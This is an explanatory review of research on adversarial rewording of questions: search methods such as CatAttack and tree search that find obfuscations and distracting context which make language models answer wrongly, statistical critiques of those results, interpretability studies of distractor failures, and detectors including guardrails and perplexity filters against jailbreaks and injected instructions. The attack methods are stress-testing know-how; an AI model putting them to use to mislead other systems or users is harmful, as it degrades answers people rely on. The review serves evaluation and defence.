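*Dive into Ambiguity* (Boxuan Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts its search from A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. A* explores the option with the shortest total length, adding the route so far to the estimated remainder. Nobody can estimate how many edits it will take to make a language model err, so the researchers instead score each rewrite by up to three distances, with lower scores being better.

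- Edit distance is the number of changes that separate the rewrite from the original, divided by the original's length.
- Centroid distance uses an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It measures how far the rewrite is from the average position of a group of paraphrases.
- Output distance compares the embedding of the model's answer with that of a chosen wrong answer. It is the only one of the three that depends on how the target model responds.

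The program generates five variants at each step and continues from the best one. The researchers tried it on 128 commonsense questions and five models, none of them a reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the search made GPT-4.1 fail within a given number of attempts.

| Search | 5 attempts | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.1 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
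| Edit distance | 15.6 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 22.7 |
| Centroid distance | 15.6 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 22.7 |
| Output distance | 12.5 | 22.7 | 23.4 | 27.3 |
| All three combined | 12.5 | 18.8 | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| Scheduled rewriting levels | 23.8 | 31.2 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| Heaviest rewriting throughout | 25.8 | 33.6 | 40.6 | 41.4 |

After 20 attempts, the search guided by output distance had found errors on about 35 questions, compared with 23 for random search. The search that combined all three distances found errors on only about four more questions than random search. That gain may be noise, since different weightings of the distances gave success rates from 13.3% to 33.6% with no clear pattern. On LLaMA2-13B, the search guided by output distance did slightly worse than random search, with a success rate of 44.5% compared with 46.1%.

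The last two rows of the table involve three levels of rewriting. At level 1, one model makes light edits. At level 2, two models each write a version and a third merges them. At level 3, several models borrow obfuscations from one another's versions before a final merge. The schedule is meant to start with light edits and use heavier ones as the variants become more alike. (The printed formula for the schedule in the table does the reverse, favouring heavy rewriting when the variants differ most.)

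Scheduling raised the success rate to 39.8%, but using level 3 throughout raised it to 41.4% and took about 15% more model calls. The improvement probably comes from heavier rewriting rather than its timing.

### The claim that rewrites converge

The reason for the schedule is what Boxuan Wang and colleagues call "semantic collapse", the tendency of repeated rewrites to become more alike. Let γₜ be the average distance of the variants from their centre at step t. Their theorem is

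γₜ₊₁ ≤ Lγₜ + Kδ, with L below 1.

If L is 0.5 and Kδ is 0.1, a spread that starts at 1 is at most 0.6 after one step and 0.4 after two, and this upper bound approaches Kδ / (1 − L) = 0.2.

The proof assumes that, apart from small disturbances, each step shrinks every variant's distance from the centre by at least the factor L. It also assumes that each new variant is within δ edits of the best previous prompt, and that one edit moves the embedding by at most K.

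The first assumption practically contains the conclusion, so the theorem gives no independent reason to believe that rewrites converge. The second is doubtful for level 3, which rewrites heavily. The measured spread fell in the experiments, but it fell faster with the schedule, which was supposed to counteract the collapse. The theorem is also only about how similar the wordings are, and it doesn't imply that later wordings cause more errors.

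### Whether the questions kept their meaning

Boxuan Wang and colleagues relied on a language model to preserve the meaning. One prompt tells it to extract the question's subject, action and intent, which the rewriters must keep, and another tells it to repair rewrites that have drifted from the original meaning. They report no human check of the results.

This gap is serious because the rewriting prompts ask for ambiguity. Output distance was the most successful of the distances against GPT-4.1, but it also reduced similarity to the original questions the most. Some of the answers counted in the 27.3% and 39.8% may therefore be reasonable responses to questions whose meaning had changed.

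A search also makes a checker's mistakes matter more, because it continues until a rewrite passes the checker and the model's answer is marked wrong. Suppose 2% of rewrites change the correct answer but still pass the checker. With 20 rewrites per question, about a third of questions will get at least one such rewrite (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%).

*SPARTA* (2025) describes a search for paraphrases that mislead models which mark the part of an image that a text refers to. Its researchers labelled 310 pairs of prompts by hand and found that the main weakness of their model-based checker was accepting too many false paraphrases (low precision). Some rewrites from one of the search methods they compared read like riddles.

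### Searching on a cheaper model

Rajeev and colleagues searched only for text to add before or after a maths problem. Their method, CatAttack, searches on a cheaper model and then tries the successful prompts on a reasoning model, because reasoning models are slow and expensive to query many times.

GPT-4o proposed the additions, DeepSeek V3 answered, and a judge model compared the answer with the reference. DeepSeek V3 initially answered 1,618 of 2,000 problems correctly. The search made up to 20 attempts on each of those 1,618 and found a prompt that led to a wrong answer for 574 of them (35%). When the researchers gave those 574 prompts to DeepSeek R1, it answered 114 incorrectly.

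A manual check showed that only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, even though GPT-4o was told to leave the original words unchanged and to criticise its own changes. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those that did. If both percentages apply to the 114 failures, about 55 were genuine.

From these results, Rajeev and colleagues chose three sentences that could follow any problem: the advice about saving 20% of earnings, the fact about cats, and "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" The last one can mislead a model by suggesting an answer. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly found that a side of a triangle was 61 long. When the question was added, R1 wrote seven times as much, ran into contradictions and answered 175.

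With the three sentences, R1's reported error rate on 225 problems tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error, which gives R1 three chances to go wrong. Three independent tries at the plain problem would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). A smaller model trained on R1's outputs went from about 2.8% to 8.0%, and three plain tries would give about 8.2%. The tripling could therefore be almost entirely due to chance.

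The results for single sentences are better evidence. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, but the fact about cats left it unchanged. Even the doubling added only three or four errors per 225 answers.

### Tree search for distracting context

*Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used a search that can return to earlier attempts. An earlier version of the paper, *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explains how the search works.

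The search starts from a multiple-choice question. For each wrong option, a model writes some added context intended to make that option more attractive. The target answers each new version five times, and the program gives the version a value of

e^(2/r) / depth,

where r is the share of correct answers and depth is the number of rounds of additions so far. At depth 1, a version that the target gets right once in five tries has a value of about 22,000, while one it gets right four times has a value of about 12. The program extends the highest-valued version next, so it concentrates on distractions that are already working. It discards versions that fail an automatic meaning check or are more than ten times as long as the original. A version succeeds when all five answers are wrong.

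Seven models averaged 84.3% accuracy on a sample of original questions and 32.3% on the versions found by the search. Distractions written in one attempt, without feedback from the target model, lowered the average only to 77.4%, so the feedback made a large difference. However, the search keeps only wordings that cause errors. In one test it found them for 59% of randomly chosen questions, so accuracy across all questions would probably fall less.

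A model is unlikely to give five wrong answers in a row by chance, but some failures still didn't repeat. The results appear to come from a search against GPT-4o-mini, which answered 18.5% of the altered questions correctly in the final test. The average accuracy of the other six models fell from about 84% to 35%. Chance errors during the search can't explain that drop, because the search didn't use those models.

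Changes to the correct answers don't explain most of the drop in accuracy either. Five students reviewed 800 altered questions and judged that the correct answer had stayed the same in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

A bigger concern is that some of the added context is evidence for the wrong answer. One question asks how drinking coffee affects growth, and the expected answer is that it has no effect. The added text mentions studies suggesting that too much caffeine in adolescence may affect bone density and "overall growth". A person who trusted that text might also choose a wrong option. The result is strong evidence that misleading context can sway these models, but weaker evidence that they can't ignore irrelevant text. Training on the examples also improved accuracy more than warnings in the prompt did.

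### Asking the plain question just as often

Any model that sometimes errs by chance will eventually fail during a long search. If it gets a question wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent tries is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

A search with 20 tries per question would then appear to succeed on almost a fifth of the questions even if the rewrites had no effect. The control is to also ask the unaltered question 20 times and count it as failed if any answer is wrong.

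The tester has to run this control, because the average error rate isn't enough to calculate its result. Suppose a model gets one question in fifty wrong half the time and never misses the others. Its average error rate is still 1%, but 20 tries at each question will produce an error on only about 2% of the questions.

The first stage of CatAttack shows why the control matters. An error rate of 2.2% per try would produce at least one failure on 35% of questions over 20 tries. That rate is plausible for DeepSeek V3, which had missed 19% of the original 2,000 problems.

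The control must also match the number of answers the search uses, which can exceed the number of attempts. The program that Boxuan Wang and colleagues used needs the target's answer to each variant to score five variants by output distance, so 20 attempts could involve about 100 answers. With a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error in 100 answers is 63%.

Their random search made GPT-4.1 fail on 18.0% of questions, which is close to the 18% above only by coincidence. After five attempts, a steady 1% error rate would produce failures on about 5% of questions, but GPT-4.1 had failed on 14.1%. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so asking the plain question 20 times would mostly produce the same answer.

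At temperature 0, a better control is to test 20 ordinary paraphrases, since even harmless rewording can change the answer when the model was close to choosing another. The random search in *Dive into Ambiguity* isn't such a control, because its rewrites were also meant to be ambiguous.

Trying more wordings of a question can raise the failure rate considerably, even without random sampling. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause factual errors, giving it no reward if a judge model decided that the meaning had changed. On questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly in plain form, one paraphrase caused an error 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five did so 26.0% of the time. The same model wrote all five without adapting them to GPT-5's answers, so the increase came from more tries. If the errors had been independent, the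 rate for five would have been about 41%, which suggests that paraphrasing was much more likely to cause errors on some questions than on others.

Hou and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to check that their rewrites, rather than repeated sampling, had caused the failures. A tester can also retest each harmful wording by sampling new answers to it and to the plain question, with the same number of tries for each. If a wording fails 15 times out of 20 and the plain question never does, the wording almost certainly lowers accuracy. If it fails only once, the error found in the search may have been due to chance.

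## Finding out why the model fails

A search can show that a wording causes errors, but not why. The right remedy depends on the cause, because a model that plans the wrong calculation needs different help from one that stops checking its work too soon.

Much of the evidence about why models fail comes from studying their internal computations. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which updates numbers called activations for every token. Attention heads are small units within a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In activation patching, a researcher copies some activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and checks whether the output changes. Researchers other than a model's developers can do this only if its weights are public.

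### How a distractor changes the plan

The most detailed account is *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, by Zhongdi Qu and Carla Gomes (September 2026). They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, on grade-school word problems. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out how much she makes a day. Qu and Gomes argue that the model solves such problems in four stages.

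- Schema abstraction, up to about layer 22, strips away Janet and the ducks. It leaves a quantity x, of which y and z get used up and the rest sells at price u.
- Operation planning, up to about layer 36, settles on the calculation (x − y − z) × u.
- Operand binding, at about layer 40, fills in the numbers: (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
- Computation, up to layer 80, produces 18.

Probes, simple classifiers trained to read one kind of information from the activations, provide evidence for three of these stages. Just before the answer, a probe detected names from the story with 78% accuracy in the early layers, but only 53%, about chance, from layer 22. The numbers became readable at layer 40, and the final answer was readable with 93% accuracy by layer 80.

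Qu and Gomes used patching because a plan is hard to find with a probe when the same calculation can take many forms. They paired problems that differed by one operation and copied the question's activations from the shorter problem into the longer one. Before layer 22, this made the model respond as if it had been given the shorter problem (an effect of 1.00, where 0 means no effect). By layer 36 the effect was 0.21, so the model had apparently already taken the operations from the question. For pairs that differed only in their numbers, the effect fell sharply at layer 40.

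The same method shows when a distractor causes an error. Qu and Gomes took 346 pairs in which the model answered correctly with neutral filler but wrongly with a misleading clause of the same length. Copying the question's activations from the filler version fully restored the correct answer's probability up to layer 22, but the effect was only 0.10 by layer 36. The error therefore seems to arise when the model plans which operations to perform. For example, if Janet's problem mentioned that five eggs were small, the model might read every number correctly and make no arithmetic mistakes, but plan to subtract those five as well and answer (16 − 3 − 4 − 5) × 2 = 8.

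### The heads involved

Qu and Gomes then looked for attention heads in layers 23 to 36 that respond to the misleading clause. They found 134 that make the model less likely to use the clause in its written solution and 163 that make it more likely. Doubling the output of the 134 heads led to correct answers on 51% of the problems the model had got wrong. Doubling the output of 135 random heads from other layers corrected 19%, so only about 32 percentage points of the improvement are specific to the chosen heads.

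Doubling the 163 heads that push towards the distractor also recovered 0.33, which is odd if those heads cause the failure. Qu and Gomes point out that they chose heads by their direct effect on a single word, but doubling a head changes everything it does throughout the solution.

The 0.51 also counts only problems that the model had failed. When Llama wrote out its reasoning, it solved 78% of the problems containing a misleading clause, so recovering half of the remaining 22% would add about 11 points. That gain would disappear if the change also made Llama fail about 14% of the problems it had already solved (0.51 × 22 / 78).

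Switching off all 297 planning heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 2% on plain problems that the model had previously solved, while switching off 297 random heads left it at 98%. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, classified samples of the resulting errors. They agreed that 91% were planning errors with the planning heads off, compared with 10% with the random heads off. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cross each 3-mile stretch of a 42-mile city, so it needs 5,572 minutes to cross the whole city. The model planned correctly but answered 5,570 with random heads off, and it answered 398 with the planning heads off.

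But the random heads are a weak control. Llama-3.3-70B has 64 heads per layer, so the 297 make up a third of all heads in those 14 layers, while the random ones were spread over the other 66 layers. Removing a third of the heads from any 14 neighbouring layers might do serious damage. Random heads from the same layers would make a fairer comparison.

The four stages also appeared in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, at different depths. Doubling heads helped less in those models, beating random heads by at most 0.15. All three models date from 2024, and only grade-school maths with misleading clauses was tested with the full set of experiments. Qu and Gomes also found signs of similar stages in questions about the relatives of fictional people, but they used only probes for these. Their account is good evidence of how one kind of distractor works, but it may not apply to indirection, shuffled sentences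 or missing details.

### Failures with no clear location

The evidence on small changes to names and number formats is less clear. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) replaced names or rewrote amounts in 677 grade-school problems, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars". Mistral 7B's answers went from right to wrong on 45.1% of the problems, Llama 3 8B's on 33.5% and Qwen2.5 7B's on 28.8%. These rates are surprisingly high for such small changes, so some of the flips may come from faulty alterations or scoring.

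For 60 failures per model, Han and colleagues copied activations from the original problem into the altered one at the positions where the two differed, one layer at a time. This corrected 43 of the failures in Llama, three in Mistral and none in Qwen. They conclude that the fault lies in a narrow set of layers in Llama but is spread out in the other two models. However, their method may have missed a narrow fault in those two. Qu and Gomes copied activations for the whole question and traced distractor failures to a particular range of layers in a larger Qwen model.

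Patching can diagnose a failure but can't serve as a repair, because it needs a correct run of the plain question to copy from. When Han and colleagues tried general repairs, such as adding a fixed correction to the activations, the best ones fixed 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. With only about 200 failures each for Llama and Qwen, the difference between those two could be due to chance.

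### Words already in the prompt

A simpler mechanism may explain why even a stray word or number does some harm. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. Llama 3.1 8B normally completes "Greece is located on the continent of" correctly, but putting the word "Asia" in front can distract it. False statements in the prompt had a stronger effect than true ones.

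Entrainment alone will rarely change an answer that the model knows well. The distracting words typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the added context multiplied it by 10 to 100, so even at the top of both ranges the probability reaches only 10%. On questions about capital cities, the distracting capital rose on average from about 1,757th place to 38th, while the right answer stayed first. The risk is greater where the model is less sure. With a distractor present, the right capital was about 2,200 times as likely as the wrong one, based on the average score gap, but the right colour for the inside of a fruit was only about 2.6 times as likely as the wrong one.

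Niu and colleagues traced the effect on capital-city questions to 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Switching them off pushed the distracting capital back to about 1,290th place and barely affected other abilities. However, each kind of question had its own set, containing 3% to 11% of the heads, so no single set can be switched off for every kind. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that Niu and colleagues looked for these heads in only one model.

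Larger models can be less swayed by false statements but more swayed by random words. In *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026), as models grew from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the boost that a false statement gave to a wrong answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Logits are the raw scores behind the probabilities, and a boost of 1.97 makes a word about seven times as likely relative to a word whose score stays the same. The models are old and small by current standards, so the trend may not continue.

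Entrainment could explain why filler lowered accuracy in Qu and Gomes's tests only when it contained a number. It is harder to connect to errors in long solutions, because the entrainment experiments measured only the next word. *Lost in the Noise* offers a partial link by showing that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, attended much more to the distractor when it answered simple arithmetic problems wrongly than when it answered correctly. But this is only a correlation, and a model that has already used a distractor in its working would naturally keep attending to it.

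### Reasoning that stops too soon

Irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave reasoning models 400 olympiad-level maths problems, with and without a long extract from Shakespeare's plays placed before them. Every model wrote less reasoning and solved fewer problems with the extract.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average reasoning tokens |
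|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 |

With the extract, the models mostly cut the checking they did after reaching a first answer. On a separate set of maths problems, the extract reduced Qwen3-32B's reasoning before its first candidate answer by 12.4% and its reasoning afterwards by 36.1%.

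To test whether the irrelevant text itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. With the irrelevant text, it also wrote "Wait" about half as often. The earlier reasoning was identical, so the irrelevant text must have caused the difference.

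Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the whole loss of accuracy, though. The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered a science question as the second turn of a conversation, yet accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to make Gemma continue reasoning, its accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the extract still present and to 71.8% with it removed. The extract therefore seems to make the checks less effective as well as less frequent. Rodionov and colleagues don't identify what happens inside the model.

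### The memorisation explanation

Another common explanation is that models answer plain questions from memory and fail when rewording breaks the match with their training data. ObfusQA and LogiQAte both looked for evidence of this by applying Min-K%++ to Llama 3.1 8B. Min-K%++ is a membership inference method, which means it estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. It examines the tokens that the model found least predictable. If even those were fairly predictable, the text gets a high score and counts as more likely to have been in the training data.

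Researchers usually judge such a test by its ROC AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect test gives 100%.

On a test of whether Llama had seen the questions before, Ghosh and colleagues report scores of 47% to 55% for ObfusQA's base questions and 38% to 45% for the obfuscated ones. They conclude that obfuscation makes the questions effectively new to the model. But 47% to 55% is close to guessing, so the test gives no real evidence that Llama had seen even the base questions. A score below 50% means that the test tended to rank texts in the wrong order, which doesn't indicate less memorisation.

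Borah and colleagues found the opposite trend and concluded that obfuscation makes models rely more on memorised patterns. They highlight a rise from 50% to 82%, but the 82% applies only to the level 2 family puzzles. The figure was 55% to 60% for the plain family puzzles and about 62% for level 1, while for the logic puzzles it rose from 49–53% to 56–59%.

Llama probably did not see the reworded puzzles in training, because Borah and colleagues created them for LogiQAte. The 82% is more likely due to stock phrases that the level 2 puzzles share, such as "great-grandfather's only grandson". Shared phrases could shift the scores of a whole group of texts whether or not the model had seen any of them.

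Researchers have known about this weakness for some time. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov et al., 2024) examined six datasets used to evaluate membership inference and found strong differences in wording between the supposed training texts and the others, which a classifier could detect without using the language model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) found that membership inference attacks barely beat guessing in most settings and were very sensitive to small changes in a text.

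Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *OLMo-Detect*, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They matched the two groups of texts for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. Min-K%++ then averaged an AUC of 0.56, and only 0.51 on data from the first stage of training. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUCs of the methods they tested changed by up to 0.42, more than the entire rise from 50% to 82%.

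*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes a better method, which clearly beats guessing but requires training several extra models for comparison. Even a perfect test would show only that a text was in the training data, and the model might still have worked out the answer rather than recalled it. A more direct experiment would be to take a model with public training data, search that data for each base question, and compare how much obfuscation lowers accuracy on questions that appear there and on equally difficult ones that don't. Memorisation may well contribute to these errors, but neither benchmark's analysis is good evidence for it.

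### Confidence and activation size

Both teams also report internal changes that accompany obfuscation. Ghosh and colleagues measured self-rated confidence, the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer. It fell by about 28% to 32% with named-entity indirection, 42% to 46% with distractors and up to 51% with contextual overload. The norm, or overall size, of the activations also dropped sharply at about layer 14 for base questions and layer 12 for obfuscated ones. They interpret the earlier drop as the model compressing the meaning too early.

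These are correlations in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The obfuscated questions are also several times longer than the base questions, and length alone could change an average taken over all tokens. Testing this would require plain questions padded to the same length, or an experiment that delays the drop and checks whether accuracy recovers.

Borah and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B read reworded puzzles, its last few layers gave much lower probabilities to the next token. They see this as a breakdown in reasoning, but convoluted sentences are harder to predict even for a model that understands them.

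### Ambiguous and general words

There is less evidence about what happens inside a model when a question is ambiguous or leaves something out. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which each invented word replaced two real ones. Some of these words were ambiguous, such as "structalade" for both "structure" and "marmelade", and others were general, such as "papango" for both "papaya" and "mango".

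When a sentence also contained one of the original words, the activations for ambiguous words shifted towards that meaning in the middle layers, while those for general words hardly moved. This suggests that a model picks a meaning for an ambiguous word but can leave a general one unspecified. However, papaya and mango are so similar that a shift between them would be hard to detect, as Regneri and colleagues acknowledge. The clarifying word also came near the end of the sentence, where they measured the activations, so it could have moved them without changing how the model interpreted the invented word.

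The study's models had only six layers and did not answer questions, so the study can't explain why leaving out a name lowered accuracy so much in CogLoadBench, where models had to find a particular earlier word.

### Diagnosing a particular failure

A tester who can't see a model's activations can still narrow down the cause of an error. The tester can first check whether the wrong answer, or a number used to reach it, comes from the added text. If so, the tester can keep the number but put it in a harmless description. If the error persists, the number's presence may be enough to cause it. If the error disappears, the model was probably treating the added text as part of the problem.

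Where the model shows its working, people who don't know which version of the question it was given can label each failure as a misreading, a wrong plan or an arithmetic slip. The working won't reveal every cause, though. In Rodionov and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B briefly dismissed the Shakespeare as irrelevant and showed no sign of confusion, but it checked its answers less. The tester should therefore also compare how much the model reasons on the plain and altered questions, over several runs of each.

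## Recognising a troublesome prompt before answering

A running system has only the prompt, without the plain question and correct answer that a tester can compare when diagnosing a failure. It must decide whether to answer the prompt as usual or treat it differently, such as by rewriting it or asking the user what they meant. A detector, which is a rule or model that scores each prompt, can help it decide, but the detector's designer first has to choose what the score should predict.

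### Obfuscation, ambiguity and error

A detector could predict that a prompt is obfuscated, that it is ambiguous, or that a particular model will answer it wrongly. A prompt can have one of these problems without the others.

Three of the four models correctly answered the question about Martin Sheen's eldest offspring even though it is obfuscated, so flagging it for them would have been wasted effort.

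A plainly worded question can still be too hard for a model. Gupta and colleagues replaced amounts in short arithmetic word problems with products. In one, Ravi gave away "7 boxes of 9 stickers each" instead of 63 stickers. Average accuracy across five models fell from 85.0% to 68.1%. Because the wording is still plain, a detector of errors should flag the harder version, but not a detector of obfuscation.

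Ambiguity can also make a reasonable answer look like an error. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) takes its title from a question to which GPT-4o answered Leicester City, while the reference answer was Manchester City. The Championship is the second division of English football, where Leicester has recently played, so GPT-4o's answer may be based on a more literal reading of the question than the reference answer.

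A detector's target should depend on what the system will do with the prompts it flags. Rewriting the prompt may help with an obfuscated question but can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, and often only the user can resolve an ambiguity.

### Why existing guardrails miss these prompts

Many services already run guardrails, but most look for harmful requests or injected instructions. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such defences. Its data included malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks, requests for harmful content and attempts to override a system's instructions, as well as benign ones, such as ordinary instructions, conversations and plain questions.

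This test would count a convoluted question about an actor's birthplace as benign, so a guardrail that flagged it would be penalised for a false alarm. The scores therefore don't measure whether a guardrail can tell a confusing harmless question from a clear one. Detectors of injected instructions have a similar gap, because a fact about how much cats sleep contains no instruction to detect.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, calls ambiguity the "Achilles' heel" of guardrails, referring to unclear intent. In his example, a request to show how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. An obfuscated question has a harmless intent, but it is hard to work out what the question means.

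Zizzo and colleagues trained three small language models to separate malicious from benign prompts. The models had ROC AUCs of at least 0.99 on familiar datasets and 0.95 to 0.98 on unfamiliar ones. The same kind of classifier might recognise obfuscated questions if it were trained on both plain and obfuscated ones, though it could learn the style of one benchmark's rewrites and miss others.

### Length and readability

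Prompt length is very easy to measure and reveals obfuscation that adds a lot of text, but not changes that leave the length the same, such as shuffling the sentences or replacing unrelated distractors with related ones.

Readability also takes little computation to estimate. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) describes it as depending mainly on word complexity and sentence length, and cites earlier research in which more readable prompts tended to get more factual answers. But a formula that counts long words and long sentences gives shuffled sentences the same score as ordered ones, and may rate a prompt as easier to read after someone adds a short, simple distractor.

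The largest study of wording gives mixed results for length. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a language model label features of 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each question, and the researchers classed the question as safe, borderline or risky by the number of false answers. Longer questions tended to be safer across all the data, but risk rose with length among questions with open-ended answers. The mixture of tasks probably explains the contradiction, and a length limit tuned on one kind of question could easily be wrong for another.

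Other features were more informative. The odds of a riskier category were 2.4 times as high for questions that lacked specificity, 1.8 times as high for those with complex clauses, and 1.3 times as high for those with excessive detail. Questions that the labelling model marked as answerable had about a third of the odds of the rest. These are correlations, so the vague questions may have led to more errors for other reasons, such as having several acceptable answers but only one on the reference list. Labelling these features also requires extra calls to a language model, which takes much more computation than counting words.

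### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a prompt of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20.

Researchers proposed perplexity filters in 2023 to catch jailbreaks that end in a string of gibberish found by a search program. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes one filter that scores the whole prompt and another that scores it in short windows, so that a few strange words stand out even in a long, fluent prompt. Both filters can also reject ordinary prompts.

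In later tests reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. The filter may need little extra computation, since a model can calculate the token probabilities as it processes the prompt.

On the broader collection that Zizzo and colleagues used, a perplexity filter caught only 9.1% of malicious prompts, and 15.3% of the prompts it flagged were malicious. These figures imply that it flagged about 9.7% of the benign prompts, so it did slightly worse than picking prompts at random.

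Adjusting the threshold may not help. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), one attack raised average perplexity in only nine of 21 examples, and the examples varied so much that any threshold would have produced many mistakes.

A perplexity filter could catch pseudo-words or a puzzle full of MD5 strings, but it might also flag a pasted error log or a list of product codes. It would probably miss most of the obfuscated prompts in this literature, because they are written in fluent English, as are distracting sentences such as the advice to save 20% of one's earnings.

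### The model's own uncertainty

A system can also estimate the model's confidence in its answer by looking at the probabilities of the answer's tokens, sampling several answers to see whether they agree, or prompting it for a confidence rating. Checking token probabilities adds little computation, but generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much as generating one. These methods usually require the system to generate an answer before deciding whether to show it.

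Measures of uncertainty work best when a question has one clear answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 of them on five models, using 539 questions in three versions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. The paper scores each measure by how well it picks out bad answers to reject, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the models, the measures scored between 0.45 and 0.64 on the single-answer questions. Mixing in the vague questions lowered every measure's score, and the range fell to between 0.34 and 0.45.

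The vague questions caused trouble because the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so they showed less uncertainty than when they got ordinary questions wrong.

Questions with several acceptable answers had the opposite effect. For example, either of the two main factions in the English Civil War was a correct answer to one question. A model that has learned both may output "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half, which looks like guessing.

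In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tried to keep ambiguous questions from inflating the predicted chance of error by estimating ambiguity separately. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can be answered with 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based only on how much the sampled answers differed in meaning put the chance of error at 73.8%. Adding the ambiguity estimate reduced it to almost zero.

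The correction was useful, but the ambiguity estimate was weak. It gave the Pac-Man question a 53% chance of being ambiguous and a question about the number of lines in a sonnet a 44% chance. Across five models and three datasets, its ROC AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.73. On AmbigQA, a set of questions that people labelled for ambiguity, individual uncertainty measures did little better than guessing, with ROC AUCs of about 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B.

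Ambiguity can therefore make a model's uncertainty look too low if it settles on one reading, or too high if it moves between several, so low uncertainty doesn't guarantee that a question is clear.

Uncertainty also only partly predicts the effects of irrelevant text. In the pseudo-word experiment from *The Illusion of Robustness*, inconsistent answers to the plain questions gave some indication of how much accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall. Measuring that inconsistency also required repeated answers to the plain question, which a running system doesn't have.

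### Disagreement across paraphrases

A system can check whether a prompt's wording affects the answer by paraphrasing the prompt and comparing the answers. If the model answers "Spain" to one version of the Estevez question and "the United States" to another, at least one answer is wrong, and the wording may be the reason. Sampling the same prompt several times shows whether the model is uncertain, but not whether the wording matters.

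Checking six paraphrases, as Watson and colleagues did, takes a lot of extra computation, both for the paraphrasing and for the six additional answers. They could count errors because they had reference answers. A deployed system has none, so it can only count disagreements, and it will miss any error that all the versions share. For example, a faithful paraphrase of the shop problem keeps the savings advice, so the model may answer $4,625 every time. Paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning will cause false alarms, as will questions with several acceptable answers.

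SmoothLLM, a related defence against jailbreaks, makes several altered copies of a prompt and checks whether the model refuses them. Zizzo and colleagues note that it can take about ten times as much computation as a single answer. On their main test it caught 74.5% of malicious prompts, but about half of the prompts it flagged were harmless.

### Asking a language model to judge clarity

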